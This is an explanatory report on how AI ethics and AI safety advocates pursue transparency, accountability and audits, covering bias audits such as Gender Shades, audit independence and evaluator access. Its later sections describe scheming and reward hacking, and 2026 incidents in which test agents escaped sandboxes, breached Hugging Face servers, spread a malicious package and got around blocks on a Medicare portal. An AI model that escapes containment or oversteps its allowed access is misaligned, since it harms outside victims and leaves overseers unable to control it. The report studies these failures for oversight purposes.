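# Transparency, accountability and third-party audits: what AI ethics and AI safety advocates both ask for

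## The two groups and the three things they ask for

Critics of the AI industry ask the companies that build and use AI systems for transparency, accountability and third-party audits. Transparency means giving outsiders information about how a company built, tested and used a system. Accountability means that companies have a duty to explain their conduct to someone who can impose consequences. In a third-party audit, someone who neither built nor uses the system checks the system or the company against stated criteria.

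AI ethics advocates are mainly concerned with harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. AI safety advocates are mainly concerned with severe harm from highly capable AI, either because someone misuses it or because people lose control of it. The two groups disagree, sometimes bitterly, about which harms deserve attention and money.

### Who the two groups are

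Typical organisations on the ethics side are the Algorithmic Justice League, known for its Gender Shades audit of face-analysis software, the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington non-profit that has worked on digital rights since 1994. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace this community's intellectual roots to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. People with that training tend to see a biased system as the product of a biased society. If a bank's model turns down black applicants, they will ask about the decades of lending decisions it learned from, and who let the bank use it, before they ask about the code.

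The safety side became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other safety organisations do technical work. METR, a non-profit, measures what the most capable models can do, and Apollo Research looks for signs of scheming, where a model hides the goals it is pursuing. Roytburg and Miller trace this tradition to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that machines far more intelligent than people could threaten human survival. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this worry into an engineering agenda, with problems such as reward hacking, where a system collects its reward without doing the task. Effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources, supplied much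 of the moral motive and many of the people.

The two groups publish about different worries. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. Racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition and the lack of recourse (a way to contest an automated decision) came up as risks only in the ethics papers. Only the safety papers used the vocabulary of catastrophic risk and of backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model. But both sets discussed transparency and weak governance, and both proposed methods for checking systems. These are researchers' papers, so they are an imperfect guide to what campaigners think.

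Many people fit neither label, and the labels themselves are poor. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses them only "for the sake of convenience" and notes that work on alignment, the effort to make AI act on human values, sometimes counts as a third camp. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay written after the row over the pause letter, argues that both labels mislead, because some of the most prominent moral philosophers working on AI are in the "safety" camp and discrimination is a matter of safety to the people it affects. The essay treats the two camps as stereotypes and says that political and demographic differences cut across them.

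Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers by counting safety and ethics keywords, and found that 83.1% of the co-author ties in their network joined people of the same category. Yet of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had matched keywords from both lists. One stray keyword is enough to classify an author as "mixed", so this figure probably overstates how many people work on both. Even so, the two groups are unlikely to be completely separate.

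### One hiring tool, three demands

To see how the three demands differ, suppose a vendor sells software that scores recorded video interviews, and an employer uses the scores to decide whom to call back.

The vendor could be fully transparent and publish what the software measures, which data it was trained on, and what share of men and of women it passes. A rejected applicant who read it all would still have nobody who is required to answer her, and she would have only the vendor's word that the numbers are right.

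Or a regulator could privately require the employer to explain the rejections, and fine it if the reasons are bad. The employer is then accountable, though the public learns nothing and nobody independent has tested the software.

Or the vendor could pay an outside firm to test the scores for bias, then neither publish the report nor act on it. That would be a third-party audit without transparency or accountability.

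HireVue, which sells interview software, hired the auditing company ORCAA to examine its assessments. According to *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy and Technology, HireVue published the audit report, but readers had to accept a legal agreement to see the results, and the report did not disclose how much influence HireVue had over how the findings were described.

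*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines an audit as a comparison between how a product performs and what someone has said it should do, made as part of a broader accountability process. The audit produces a finding, and whether that finding has any consequences depends on who receives it and what power they have.

### Evaluation, red-teaming, audit, certification, assurance

These terms are worth keeping apart because people who write about AI often use them interchangeably, which Bogen blames for many mismatched expectations.

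An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For the hiring tool, a tester might submit pairs of interviews that differ only in the speaker's accent and compare the scores. For a general-purpose model, the tester might check whether it can break into a computer network. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more widely, for any measurement of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. It distinguishes evaluation from verification, which means confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power went into training a model.

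In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to make the system misbehave. Bogen points out that the name covers two rather different exercises. One is a search for harms that nobody foresaw, which calls for many kinds of people who are free to explore. The other is a test of whether a given safeguard holds, which is better done by a few specialists with a fixed protocol.

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to establish that its statements are accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both. A thousand test results from the hiring tool are evidence, but they become part of an audit only when someone compares them with a rule or a promise. An audit can also use evidence that involves no testing, such as minutes of the meeting at which managers decided to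 launch.

Certification goes beyond an audit: a recognised body declares that a system or company has met a standard, and others may then rely on that declaration without reading the audit. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse, or at least be reviewed, when the certified system or company changes materially. Assurance is the justified confidence that audits and certification are supposed to give people who cannot check for themselves. It comes in degrees, since an auditor who took the company's documents on trust can vouch for less than one who looked for what they left out.

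In notes on outside risk assessment, Buck, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, draws a further distinction that applies across these terms, between producing facts and analysing evidence. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute produce facts when they test models for dangerous capabilities. When METR reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, it was analysing evidence, most of which came from the company. Buck finds it odd that so many writers on audits, including Brundage and colleagues, treat the two as one, because they require different skills and it isn't obvious that one organisation should do both. That seems right, since someone who is good at breaking into servers may not be especially good at judging whether a two-hundred-page argument is coherent.

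### How independent is the checker?

Auditors usually classify checks by who performs them, and Raji and colleagues apply the same scheme to AI. In a first-party check, a company examines its own product. In a second-party check, a customer or someone the customer hires examines it, as when a city government tests the interview software before buying it. In a third-party check, an ostensibly independent body is brought in to examine the product, usually against standards set in advance.

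People disagree about whether a paid consultant counts as a third party. If HireVue pays ORCAA to audit its software, many would call ORCAA a third party because it neither built nor uses the software. Raji and colleagues observe that others would deny that this is external oversight, because of the payment. They also note that journalists, academics and campaigners do not conventionally count as auditors, although they have uncovered some of the worst failures of automated systems.

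Bogen's answer is to replace the boxes with a scale. What matters is how much control the company has over which systems the checker looks at, which questions the checker may ask and what happens to the findings, and also whether the checker hopes for more work from the same company or its peers. She marks three regions on the scale:

| Independence | Who typically does the checking | What the position gives, and what it costs |
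|---|---|---|
| Low | The developer's own staff, sometimes with outside partners | Close knowledge of the system, but the company decides what to test and what to disclose |
| Moderate | Outside firms, researchers or public institutes working under an agreement with the company | Some access to documents and unreleased products, with some risk of influence |
| High | Journalists, academics and advocacy groups without ties to the company, and reviewers acting under a court or regulator | Freedom to ask and publish, though those without legal backing often see only the public product |

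Bogen rates both the HireVue audit and an audit of pymetrics, another hiring company, as moderately independent, though the two differed a lot. The academics who examined pymetrics' software published their contract, test protocol and budget. Their university received the money as a research grant before they delivered any results, and the company could edit the findings only to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still criticised even this arrangement for apparent conflicts of interest. Bogen's example of a more independent audit comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which governs automated hiring tools. Under that law, an independent auditor must have had no part in using or developing the tool, and must have no employment relationship with its vendor and no financial or material interest in the company under audit.

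The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several developers of the most capable models, sorts outside assessments by the function they serve for the developer. Confirmation means examining the developer's own work, by rerunning its tests, reviewing whether they measure what they are meant to measure, or checking the reasoning that leads from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe. Robustness means testing the same safety claims with methods the outsider chooses, including attempts to defeat the safeguards. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff the developer lacks, as when a biosecurity specialist designs a test for in-house use.

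Confirmation and robustness could both be part of an audit. Supplementation mostly could not, because the Forum says it is less about evaluating safety claims than about extending the developer's own capacity. It would rank near the bottom of Bogen's scale no matter who employs the specialist. So readers can't tell from a company's statement that outside experts took part in testing whether anyone checked the company.

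### From training to release

The hiring tool is a narrow product, but safety advocates focus mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, so a model stops qualifying as newer ones surpass it.

A developer trains such a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well, and then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Along the way, the developer saves snapshots, called checkpoints. Employees may then use the model inside the company, to write code or do research, long before anyone outside can. Some models are never released, while others go to selected customers first and to the public later, usually with a system card, the developer's published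 account of the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Companies that use the model in their own products are called deployers, and the developer is often one too. The developer keeps changing the model and the software around it after release, so an audit's conclusions can become outdated within days or weeks.

An audit can take place at any of these points, and its timing affects what it can find. During training, an auditor could examine checkpoints and the decisions behind them. During internal use, an auditor could check whether the company monitors what its own models do. After release, an auditor could study the model's effects on real users. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo, which is preparing to work inside developers,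 objects that some of the worst dangers may arise earlier, for instance if a model in internal use tampers with the training of its successor.

That practice has started to change. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this arrangement but considers it weaker than what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Outside assessors who work inside a developer with some of the access an employee has are called embedded evaluators.

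Both companies chose their own evaluators, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes negotiations in October over what those evaluators could publish. The same difficulties arise with the interview software. Should the auditor examine the model, the company that built it, or its effects on the people it is used on? How much may the auditor see, and how much of that may the public see? Who picks and pays the auditor? Can anyone trust the test results, especially if a model can tell that it is being tested? Does anyone have to act on a bad result? Some critics also doubt that audits were the right thing to ask for.

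## Why AI ethics advocates want audits

AI ethics advocates ask for audits because people harmed by automated decisions have difficulty finding out what went wrong. Many never learn that software was involved. Those who do can't inspect it, and its owner is usually a company or government agency with far more money and all the records. They therefore need an independent auditor to examine the software on their behalf.

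*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) cites cases in which software wrongly denied people of colour welfare benefits, kidney transplants and mortgages, and in which biased face recognition contributed to wrongful arrests. A journalist who audits algorithms told the researchers that algorithms do the most harm where people are least able to see them.

Suppose a lender's software turns down a woman's mortgage application. Even if she learns that software made the decision, she can't tell from her own refusal whether it treats people like her worse than others. To find out, she would have to compare thousands of decisions, and only the lender has those.

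The lender could make that comparison itself, but it may prefer not to know the result. Liz O'Sullivan, then chief executive of the auditing firm Parity, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that many legal teams feel safer not knowing how far their models discriminate. An internal auditor at a social media company had heard companies reason that if they looked for a problem, they would find one and have to fix it. In the survey that accompanied these interviews, 89% of respondents agreed that companies act on ethical problems in AI only under public pressure. Most respondents were researchers, advocates or auditors, so the figure measures opinion in the field rather than what companies do, though the incentive they describe is plausible.

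### Gender Shades

An early example of what outsiders could find came in 2016, when ProPublica journalists analysed software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They found that it wrongly flagged black defendants as future reoffenders more often than white defendants. The best-known audit of a commercial AI product followed in 2018. According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, it grew out of Joy Buolamwini's master's thesis at MIT, which she began after face-detection systems had trouble with her face.

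In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels faces in photographs as male or female. They first looked at two photo collections that researchers used to test such software. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the first, a US government benchmark, so a product could fail on most of them and still score well.

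The researchers therefore built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of six parliaments, all with a high share of women. Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa supplied mostly darker faces, and Iceland, Finland and Sweden mostly lighter ones. A dermatologist assigned each face a type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers treated the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". They used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers a wide range of skin tones.

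The table gives the share of faces in each group that the software mislabelled in April and May 2017.

| Company | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Two of the three products mislabelled about one darker-skinned woman in three, but a company that published only the "everyone" column could have claimed its product was ready for the market. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the test set and accounted for well over half of each product's errors. Splitting the results by sex alone or by skin type alone would have shown a gap but hidden how much of it came from one group.

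Poor photography can't explain most of the gap. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the pictures were good and consistent and the parliament included both lighter and darker members. They found the same pattern there, and every error Microsoft's software made on the South African portraits was on a darker-skinned woman. Only 91 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned, so the exact rates for them are imprecise.

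The actual cause is much less clear. The companies had not said what data they trained on, and the auditors could only submit pictures and read the results. The auditors suggested that darker skin might go together with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training data. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) investigated the causes. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cited an analysis in which skin type itself had hardly any effect, and still described the causes as poorly understood. This matters less for the advocates' purpose than it might seem, because a customer needs to know that the product fails a third of the time for some of the people it will be used on, and the vendor is in a better position than anyone else to work out why.

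The audit also covered only three products at one point in time, and it used the companies' own two labels for sex, which leave out transgender people. Guessing someone's sex from a photograph is a different task from identifying a suspect, though fear of police face recognition partly motivated the work.

### A health-care score that predicted the wrong thing

Software can also discriminate while doing its job well. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that US health systems use to pick out patients for extra help. According to a set of slides on the study, *dissecting algorithmic bias*, 70 million patients pass through this software each year.

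Patients with the same score get the same treatment, so on average they should be equally ill. The researchers compared the actual health of black and white patients at each score and found that the black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

This happened because the software predicted how much each patient would cost, which is an unreliable stand-in for illness. Sick people use more care, but black patients have less access to it, so the health system spends less on them than on equally ill white patients. If two patients have equally bad diabetes but one seldom sees a doctor because the nearest clinic is far away, she costs less, gets a lower score, and loses her place in the programme to someone healthier. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the bias would raise the share of black patients among those who get extra help from 17.7% to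 46.5%.

Unlike *Gender Shades*, the study identified the cause and so pointed to a remedy. To do that, the researchers needed data on patients' health as well as their scores, and a patient wondering about her own score would never have had that data. The study also shows that an audit's result depends on what the auditor asks. According to the slides, the software predicted costs accurately, so an auditor who asked only whether it worked as designed would probably have passed it.

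### After the auditors named the companies

Advocates wanted to know whether companies would fix a bias once it became public. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) went back to the face-analysis companies to find out.

The original auditors borrowed a procedure from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw warns the vendor privately before making it public. On 19 December 2017 they sent their paper to the three companies, with all company names removed. The *New York Times* published the names on 9 February 2018, and the auditors presented them at an academic conference two weeks later. They deliberately named several competitors at once, so that if one fixed its product, the others would look worse for not doing so.

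In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the current versions of all three products, and through software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. All three original companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the best- and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++. IBM updated first, after 66 days compared with roughly 190 for the other two, but it only halved its gap, from 34.4 points to 16.7. Amazon's software mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%.

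This is decent evidence that the audit made a difference. The improvement came within months, and it was largest for the group the auditors had singled out. The companies had no copy of the test set to train on. Amazon, which the auditors had not yet named, did about as badly on darker-skinned women in 2018 as IBM and Face++ had in 2017.

It can't show how big the difference was, though. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products may have been improving too, and their overall error rates in 2018 (8.7% and 6.6%) were already lower than those of IBM and Face++ the year before. The two companies also weren't a proper control group. Raji and Buolamwini picked Kairos partly because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, so it knew about the problem, and picked Amazon because police were using its face recognition. IBM had its new version ready around the time the audit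 became public, so the private warning, which came with a deadline, may have led to much of IBM's improvement.

There is also a limit to how far the result generalizes, because the companies could fix this problem without giving up any customers. Public naming might achieve much less where the profitable way to run a system is also harmful, or where the public has never heard of the supplier. Some people may also not want a gender classifier used on them, even if it works equally well on everyone. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that accountability should include consent and redress, which their paper did not cover.

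### What they propose

Some of the same people also wanted earlier audits, inside the companies. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a framework for a company's own staff to audit a system throughout its development. Each stage produces documents that feed into a final audit report.

Auditors who work on their own employer's systems have advantages over outside auditors. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, about half of the outside auditors said they lacked access to the data or the technical parts, while none of the internal auditors did. Internal auditors can also stop a product before it harms anyone. In 2018 it became public that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. But companies seldom publish such reviews, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a company followed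 the recommendations.

That is why the same line of work moved on to outside oversight. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues drew on audits in other fields to ask what would make independent checks of AI effective. They focused on the conditions auditors work under: who has a conflict of interest, who can get access, how clear the standards are and whether anyone sees the findings. Even a skilled auditor may achieve very little if none of this is settled.

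Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 438 people at 189 organisations whose work touched on AI audits, interviewed ten leading figures and received 152 survey responses. Only 56 of the respondents had taken part in an audit, and nearly all came from the United States, Britain or the European Union, so the results describe a small and fairly Western profession as it was in 2022.

The auditors' main complaint was that companies didn't have to act on their findings. Of the 43 who answered the question, 65% had no commitment from the company to fix what they found within a set time. Most (80%) had recommended changes that the company never made. Only four could provide a link to any audit results, and several blamed confidentiality agreements with their clients.

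The paper therefore recommends that the law require builders and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clear standards and publish the key findings. It also says that people should know when an algorithm is making a decision about them, and that regulators should set up a standard way to report harm, with auditors using the reports. Respondents broadly supported these recommendations: 95% wanted mandatory audits, though they split over whether to cover every system or only high-stakes ones, and 82% wanted mandatory disclosure. The 95% figure may be slightly inflated, since auditors would gain business from a law requiring audits.

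The remaining two proposals were more contentious. One was to evaluate and perhaps accredit auditors, and the other was to involve the people most likely to suffer harm. Many feared that accreditation would become a rubber stamp, or a licence that would shut out journalists and community groups.

The main difference between this group's idea of an audit and a technical test is the involvement of affected people. Auditors have to decide what to look for before they can measure it. A statistician with a spreadsheet of benefit decisions can compare approval rates, but may not think to ask whether claimants understood the form, or what happened to those who appealed. O'Sullivan said that the data were almost the least interesting thing an audit produced, because the harm comes from circumstances that auditors discover only by talking to users.

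Auditors rarely involve the people at risk. Of the 46 who answered, 41% called this involvement critical to their work, but only two could point to documents showing that they had done it. Client confidentiality may explain some of the gap. But an internal auditor at a social media company described plenty of pleasant workshops with sticky notes and reported never seeing one lead to a change in the model, the code or the data. Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, said that holding a public meeting wasn't enough, and that involving people often meant taking the train to where they live and sitting with them.

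### Which audits had consequences

By 2024 there were enough audits to examine which had led to change. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) compares 341 academic audit papers from 2018 to 2022 with the work of journalists, campaign groups, law firms, government bodies and consultancies. It defines an audit broadly as any independent assessment of an identified target that aims at accountability, including newspaper investigations and the research behind some lawsuits.

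They found that most academic audits only measured something. Among papers that tested a particular product or model, 32.5% of the abstracts mentioned some form of "bias" and only 14% mentioned "accountability". Papers rarely demanded a specific change, and their effects were mostly unclear. One exception besides *Gender Shades* was an audit that led to the withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset for training image software.

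A smaller group of academic papers went beyond the model to cover the people and institutions around it. For one, researchers held workshops with child-welfare workers and with families affected by the agencies' algorithms. A third of the abstracts in this group mentioned accountability, but the group is too small for that figure to mean much.

Journalists had the most impressive record. Birhane and colleagues credit investigations by ProPublica and the technology news outlet The Markup with helping to end the use of an algorithm that favoured rich patients in cities for liver transplants. They also connect this reporting to a settlement with the US Department of Justice that made Facebook stop using a tool for targeting housing advertisements. Campaigners and lawyers also succeeded. The American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction in Idaho against welfare cuts that an algorithm had determined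 for people with developmental disabilities. In Britain, the legal group Foxglove got the Home Office to drop an algorithm for sorting visa applications.

The effects of audits by consultancies that companies hire were mostly impossible to see. ORCAA's audit of HireVue, the interview-software company, is one partial exception. HireVue stopped analysing applicants' faces, but according to Birhane and colleagues, it announced changes only after a privacy group had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission.

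They argue that an audit's success depends more on what the auditor sets out to do than on how good the measurements are or whether the audit happens before or after launch. An auditor who names a target, says what should change and takes the finding to people who can press for it tends to get further. They criticise ORCAA's audit of HireVue as too general to support any particular demand.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison behind it is uneven. The academic sample included hundreds of papers, some of them obscure, whereas the journalists came from two of the most prominent outlets in the field and the campaigners from six prominent organisations. A random sample of newspaper stories about algorithms would surely look less impressive. Consultancies keep much of their work confidential, so some of it may have led to repairs that nobody outside heard about. In several of the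 success stories, a court or a government department forced the change, so it is hard to say how much the audit added, though without it the court might have had nothing to act on.

The cases support asking for more than a greater number of audits. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) concludes from the review that an auditor should be able to explain why the system is being assessed, what the assessment is meant to achieve, and how it will be done. Without these explanations, a company can use a weak audit to look accountable, which critics call audit-washing.

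The advocates also want to protect the outsiders who already do audits. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that Europe's audit system needs researchers and civil society groups alongside official inspections. Birhane and colleagues point out that companies can ignore these outsiders or retaliate against them. One journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the biggest obstacle was probably legal. Collecting public data automatically often breaks a website's terms of service, and in the United States it was still unclear whether that could be a crime.

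## Why AI safety advocates want audits

Buolamwini and Gebru could audit face-analysis software without the vendors' help, because anyone who submitted enough portraits would see the errors. AI safety advocates worry about dangers that outsiders can't find this way, some of which might do too much damage for anyone to learn from them afterwards. They want auditors to find such dangers early, which would require access to much more than the public product.

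### Who knows what a model can do

A frontier model can have a dangerous ability that its customers never encounter. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters won't find out that the same model can break into a server, because she never asks it to, and if she did, the filters on the public version would probably stop it. To measure the ability, the developer has to remove the filters and give the model difficult tasks. Unwanted aims may be even harder to notice, because a model that behaves well in conversation could behave differently once it has tools, time and an opportunity to cheat.

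The people who run tests on frontier AI models know things that governments don't. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described to US senators a gap between the discussion inside leading AI companies and the discussion outside them (*Written testimony of Helen Toner*, 2024). Freedman and Hadfield point out in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that most of the expertise is inside the companies too. A regulator could hire a statistician to read a mortgage lender's records, but many of the people able to interpret a frontier developer's test results work for that developer or its rivals.

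Commercial pressure affects how developers interpret what they know. A company that finds a serious danger may have to delay a product while its rivals go on selling theirs, so even without lying, it has a motive to read an ambiguous result favourably. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) suggests that a developer's own auditors may be lenient because they don't want to seem to be slowing down their colleagues. According to the paper, outsiders should feel less of this pressure, unless developers can choose their auditors and so favour the cheapest. Developers also have a commercial reason to be careful, since a disaster could lose them customers and perhaps their freedom to operate, but they would bear only part of the damage.

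AI models could harm people who never used them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) contrasts AI with cars and toys, where the main risk is to the buyer and it makes sense to run crash tests or check for choking hazards before the product goes on sale. A car buyer can also read reviews or choose another make, while the victim of a cyberattack by somebody else's model has no such choice.

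If all this is right, someone other than the developer should check its models. The checker need not be a private auditor, since a government inspectorate with enough skilled staff could do the job. But any checker might fail to find the danger in time.

### Why a test before release is not enough

METR noted in January 2025 that many developers' safety policies, like its own past work, focused on testing models before public release. Before its release, a model in internal use may have had access to company code and passwords for months, and thieves could have stolen the model. Auditors who wait for a release will also never examine models that the company keeps internal.

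Testing can also be dangerous. A model under test may be able to reach strangers' computers and harm people outside the test. It is also likely to be at its most dangerous then, because the testers have switched off safeguards to see what it can do. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), which reported on the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, noted that some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge during tests.

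### How Apollo Research expects audits to help

Apollo's 2023 essay gives the fullest account of how audits might prevent a catastrophe. Apollo audits models, so it has an interest in the answer, but the essay also lists ways its plan could fail. The essay starts with the chain of causes that leads to an AI system's effects on the world. People in a company make decisions that shape a training run, the run produces a model with certain abilities and tendencies, and the company gives the model tools and access that let it use them. An auditor could intervene at any of these points.

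Tests of the model itself can reveal a dangerous ability or aim before anyone gives the model the means to act on it. Apollo also claims, more ambitiously, that good tests would turn alignment from a "single-shot" problem into a "many-shot" one. Suppose a developer has a new training method meant to stop models from deceiving people. Without reliable tests, the developer may discover the method's failure only when a released model causes a disaster. Reliable tests let the developer catch the deception in the laboratory, change the method and try again, as engineers do with most other technology. Apollo adds that a demonstration of, say, superhuman hacking could persuade politicians who find the theoretical arguments remote.

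An audit of training would come earlier and aim to prevent a dangerous model from being created. The auditor would examine the data, the computing power and the design of the training run, and might use tests on smaller models of the same type to judge whether a larger one is safe to train. If the data included detailed instructions for making a pathogen more contagious, for example, the auditor could ask the developer to remove them.

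Deployment audits cover the access that a company plans to give. A model may be safe for a dozen researchers to use on an isolated computer but unsafe for the public to use with an internet connection, so the auditor has to assess each proposed combination of users and tools. Security audits would cover unintended access, including whether thieves could copy the model's weights, whether users could prompt it to bypass its safeguards, and whether the model could escape its test environment. Apollo also proposes that auditors examine how the company makes decisions, including whether its managers have good reasons to put safety first.

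These audits can be useful without catching every flaw, and several independent audits should catch more than one would. But Apollo concedes that behavioural tests can at best prove that a model has a dangerous ability, and can't prove that it lacks one. Apollo also assumes that someone can make developers act on bad findings, but in 2023 auditors could only make recommendations.

Apollo notes that auditing a model only after training relies on the model being unable to escape before then. That assumption has become less plausible. The "many-shot" argument depends on a similar one, because a developer can tolerate repeated failures only if each one stays in the laboratory.

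### Flight recorders for AI

Proposals for AI safety audits predate the worry about chatbots. Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues (2021), in *Governing AI safety through independent audits*, considered self-driving cars, medical devices and trading systems, and cited the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. The group included NASA engineers and a former chairman of the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Their case doesn't depend on forecasts of machines more intelligent than people, so sceptics of such forecasts should find it easier to accept.

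They proposed three things for auditors to check. Developers and operators should assess a system's risks before anyone uses it, including the risks to people who don't use it but are affected by it. The system should keep a record while it runs so that investigators can reconstruct a failure. It should also comply with the rules of the place and industry in which it operates, with an oversight board for each industry to settle doubtful cases. Auditors would judge companies against pass-or-fail rules.

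Falco and colleagues took financial auditing as a model. The United States introduced common accounting principles in 1973 and soon required listed companies to follow them. They argue that people now trust audited accounts, except in cases of fraud such as Enron. Fraud is a large exception, because safety advocates want auditors partly to catch companies that misrepresent their position. Yes-or-no rules also require agreement on what counts as safe, and Falco and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet written an equivalent of a building code for highly automated systems.

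Their comparison with aircraft is more useful here. Flight recorders have helped make flying very safe, but only because trained investigators read the data, interview witnesses and study near misses as well as crashes. In 2026, AI developers had extensive records of what their models did in tests, but for weeks or months either nobody read the relevant ones or nobody understood them.

### Three breaches and their dates

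In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into computers: GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model it never intended to release. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, in an environment meant to be closed off from the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents got out on 8 July through an unknown flaw in Artifactory, the software that supplied them with code packages. They went looking for solutions to their test on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

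Hugging Face caught the attack and announced it on 16 July. It didn't know whose agent was responsible, but it had also informed the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring detected agents tampering with its internal systems. A day later, its investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and linked the agents to the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

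That announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. In one case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers, including one at a security company that the model had never targeted. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

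In the third case, an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending during an internal test. On 19 June, Australian time, it got around the blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read files that weren't public. OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

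OpenAI's security team had a record of the breach by 12 August and reported it on 10 September, in an email to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, according to documents the government later gave to parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the documents day by day.

| Breach | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the developer told the victim | When the public heard |
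|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |

These delays matter because a victim who doesn't know about a breach can't change its passwords or fix the vulnerability. The fault in Anthropic's tests also went unnoticed from April until late July, so other runs could have escaped in the same way. In the Medicare case, 83 days passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. It had known for at least 29 of those days, a wait that ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* says OpenAI attributed to "validating and investigating the facts". Government staff then took a day and a half to open the email, and nine days passed before the prime minister's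 office heard. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister also wanted to know why government systems had missed the intrusion.

### How the breaches came to light

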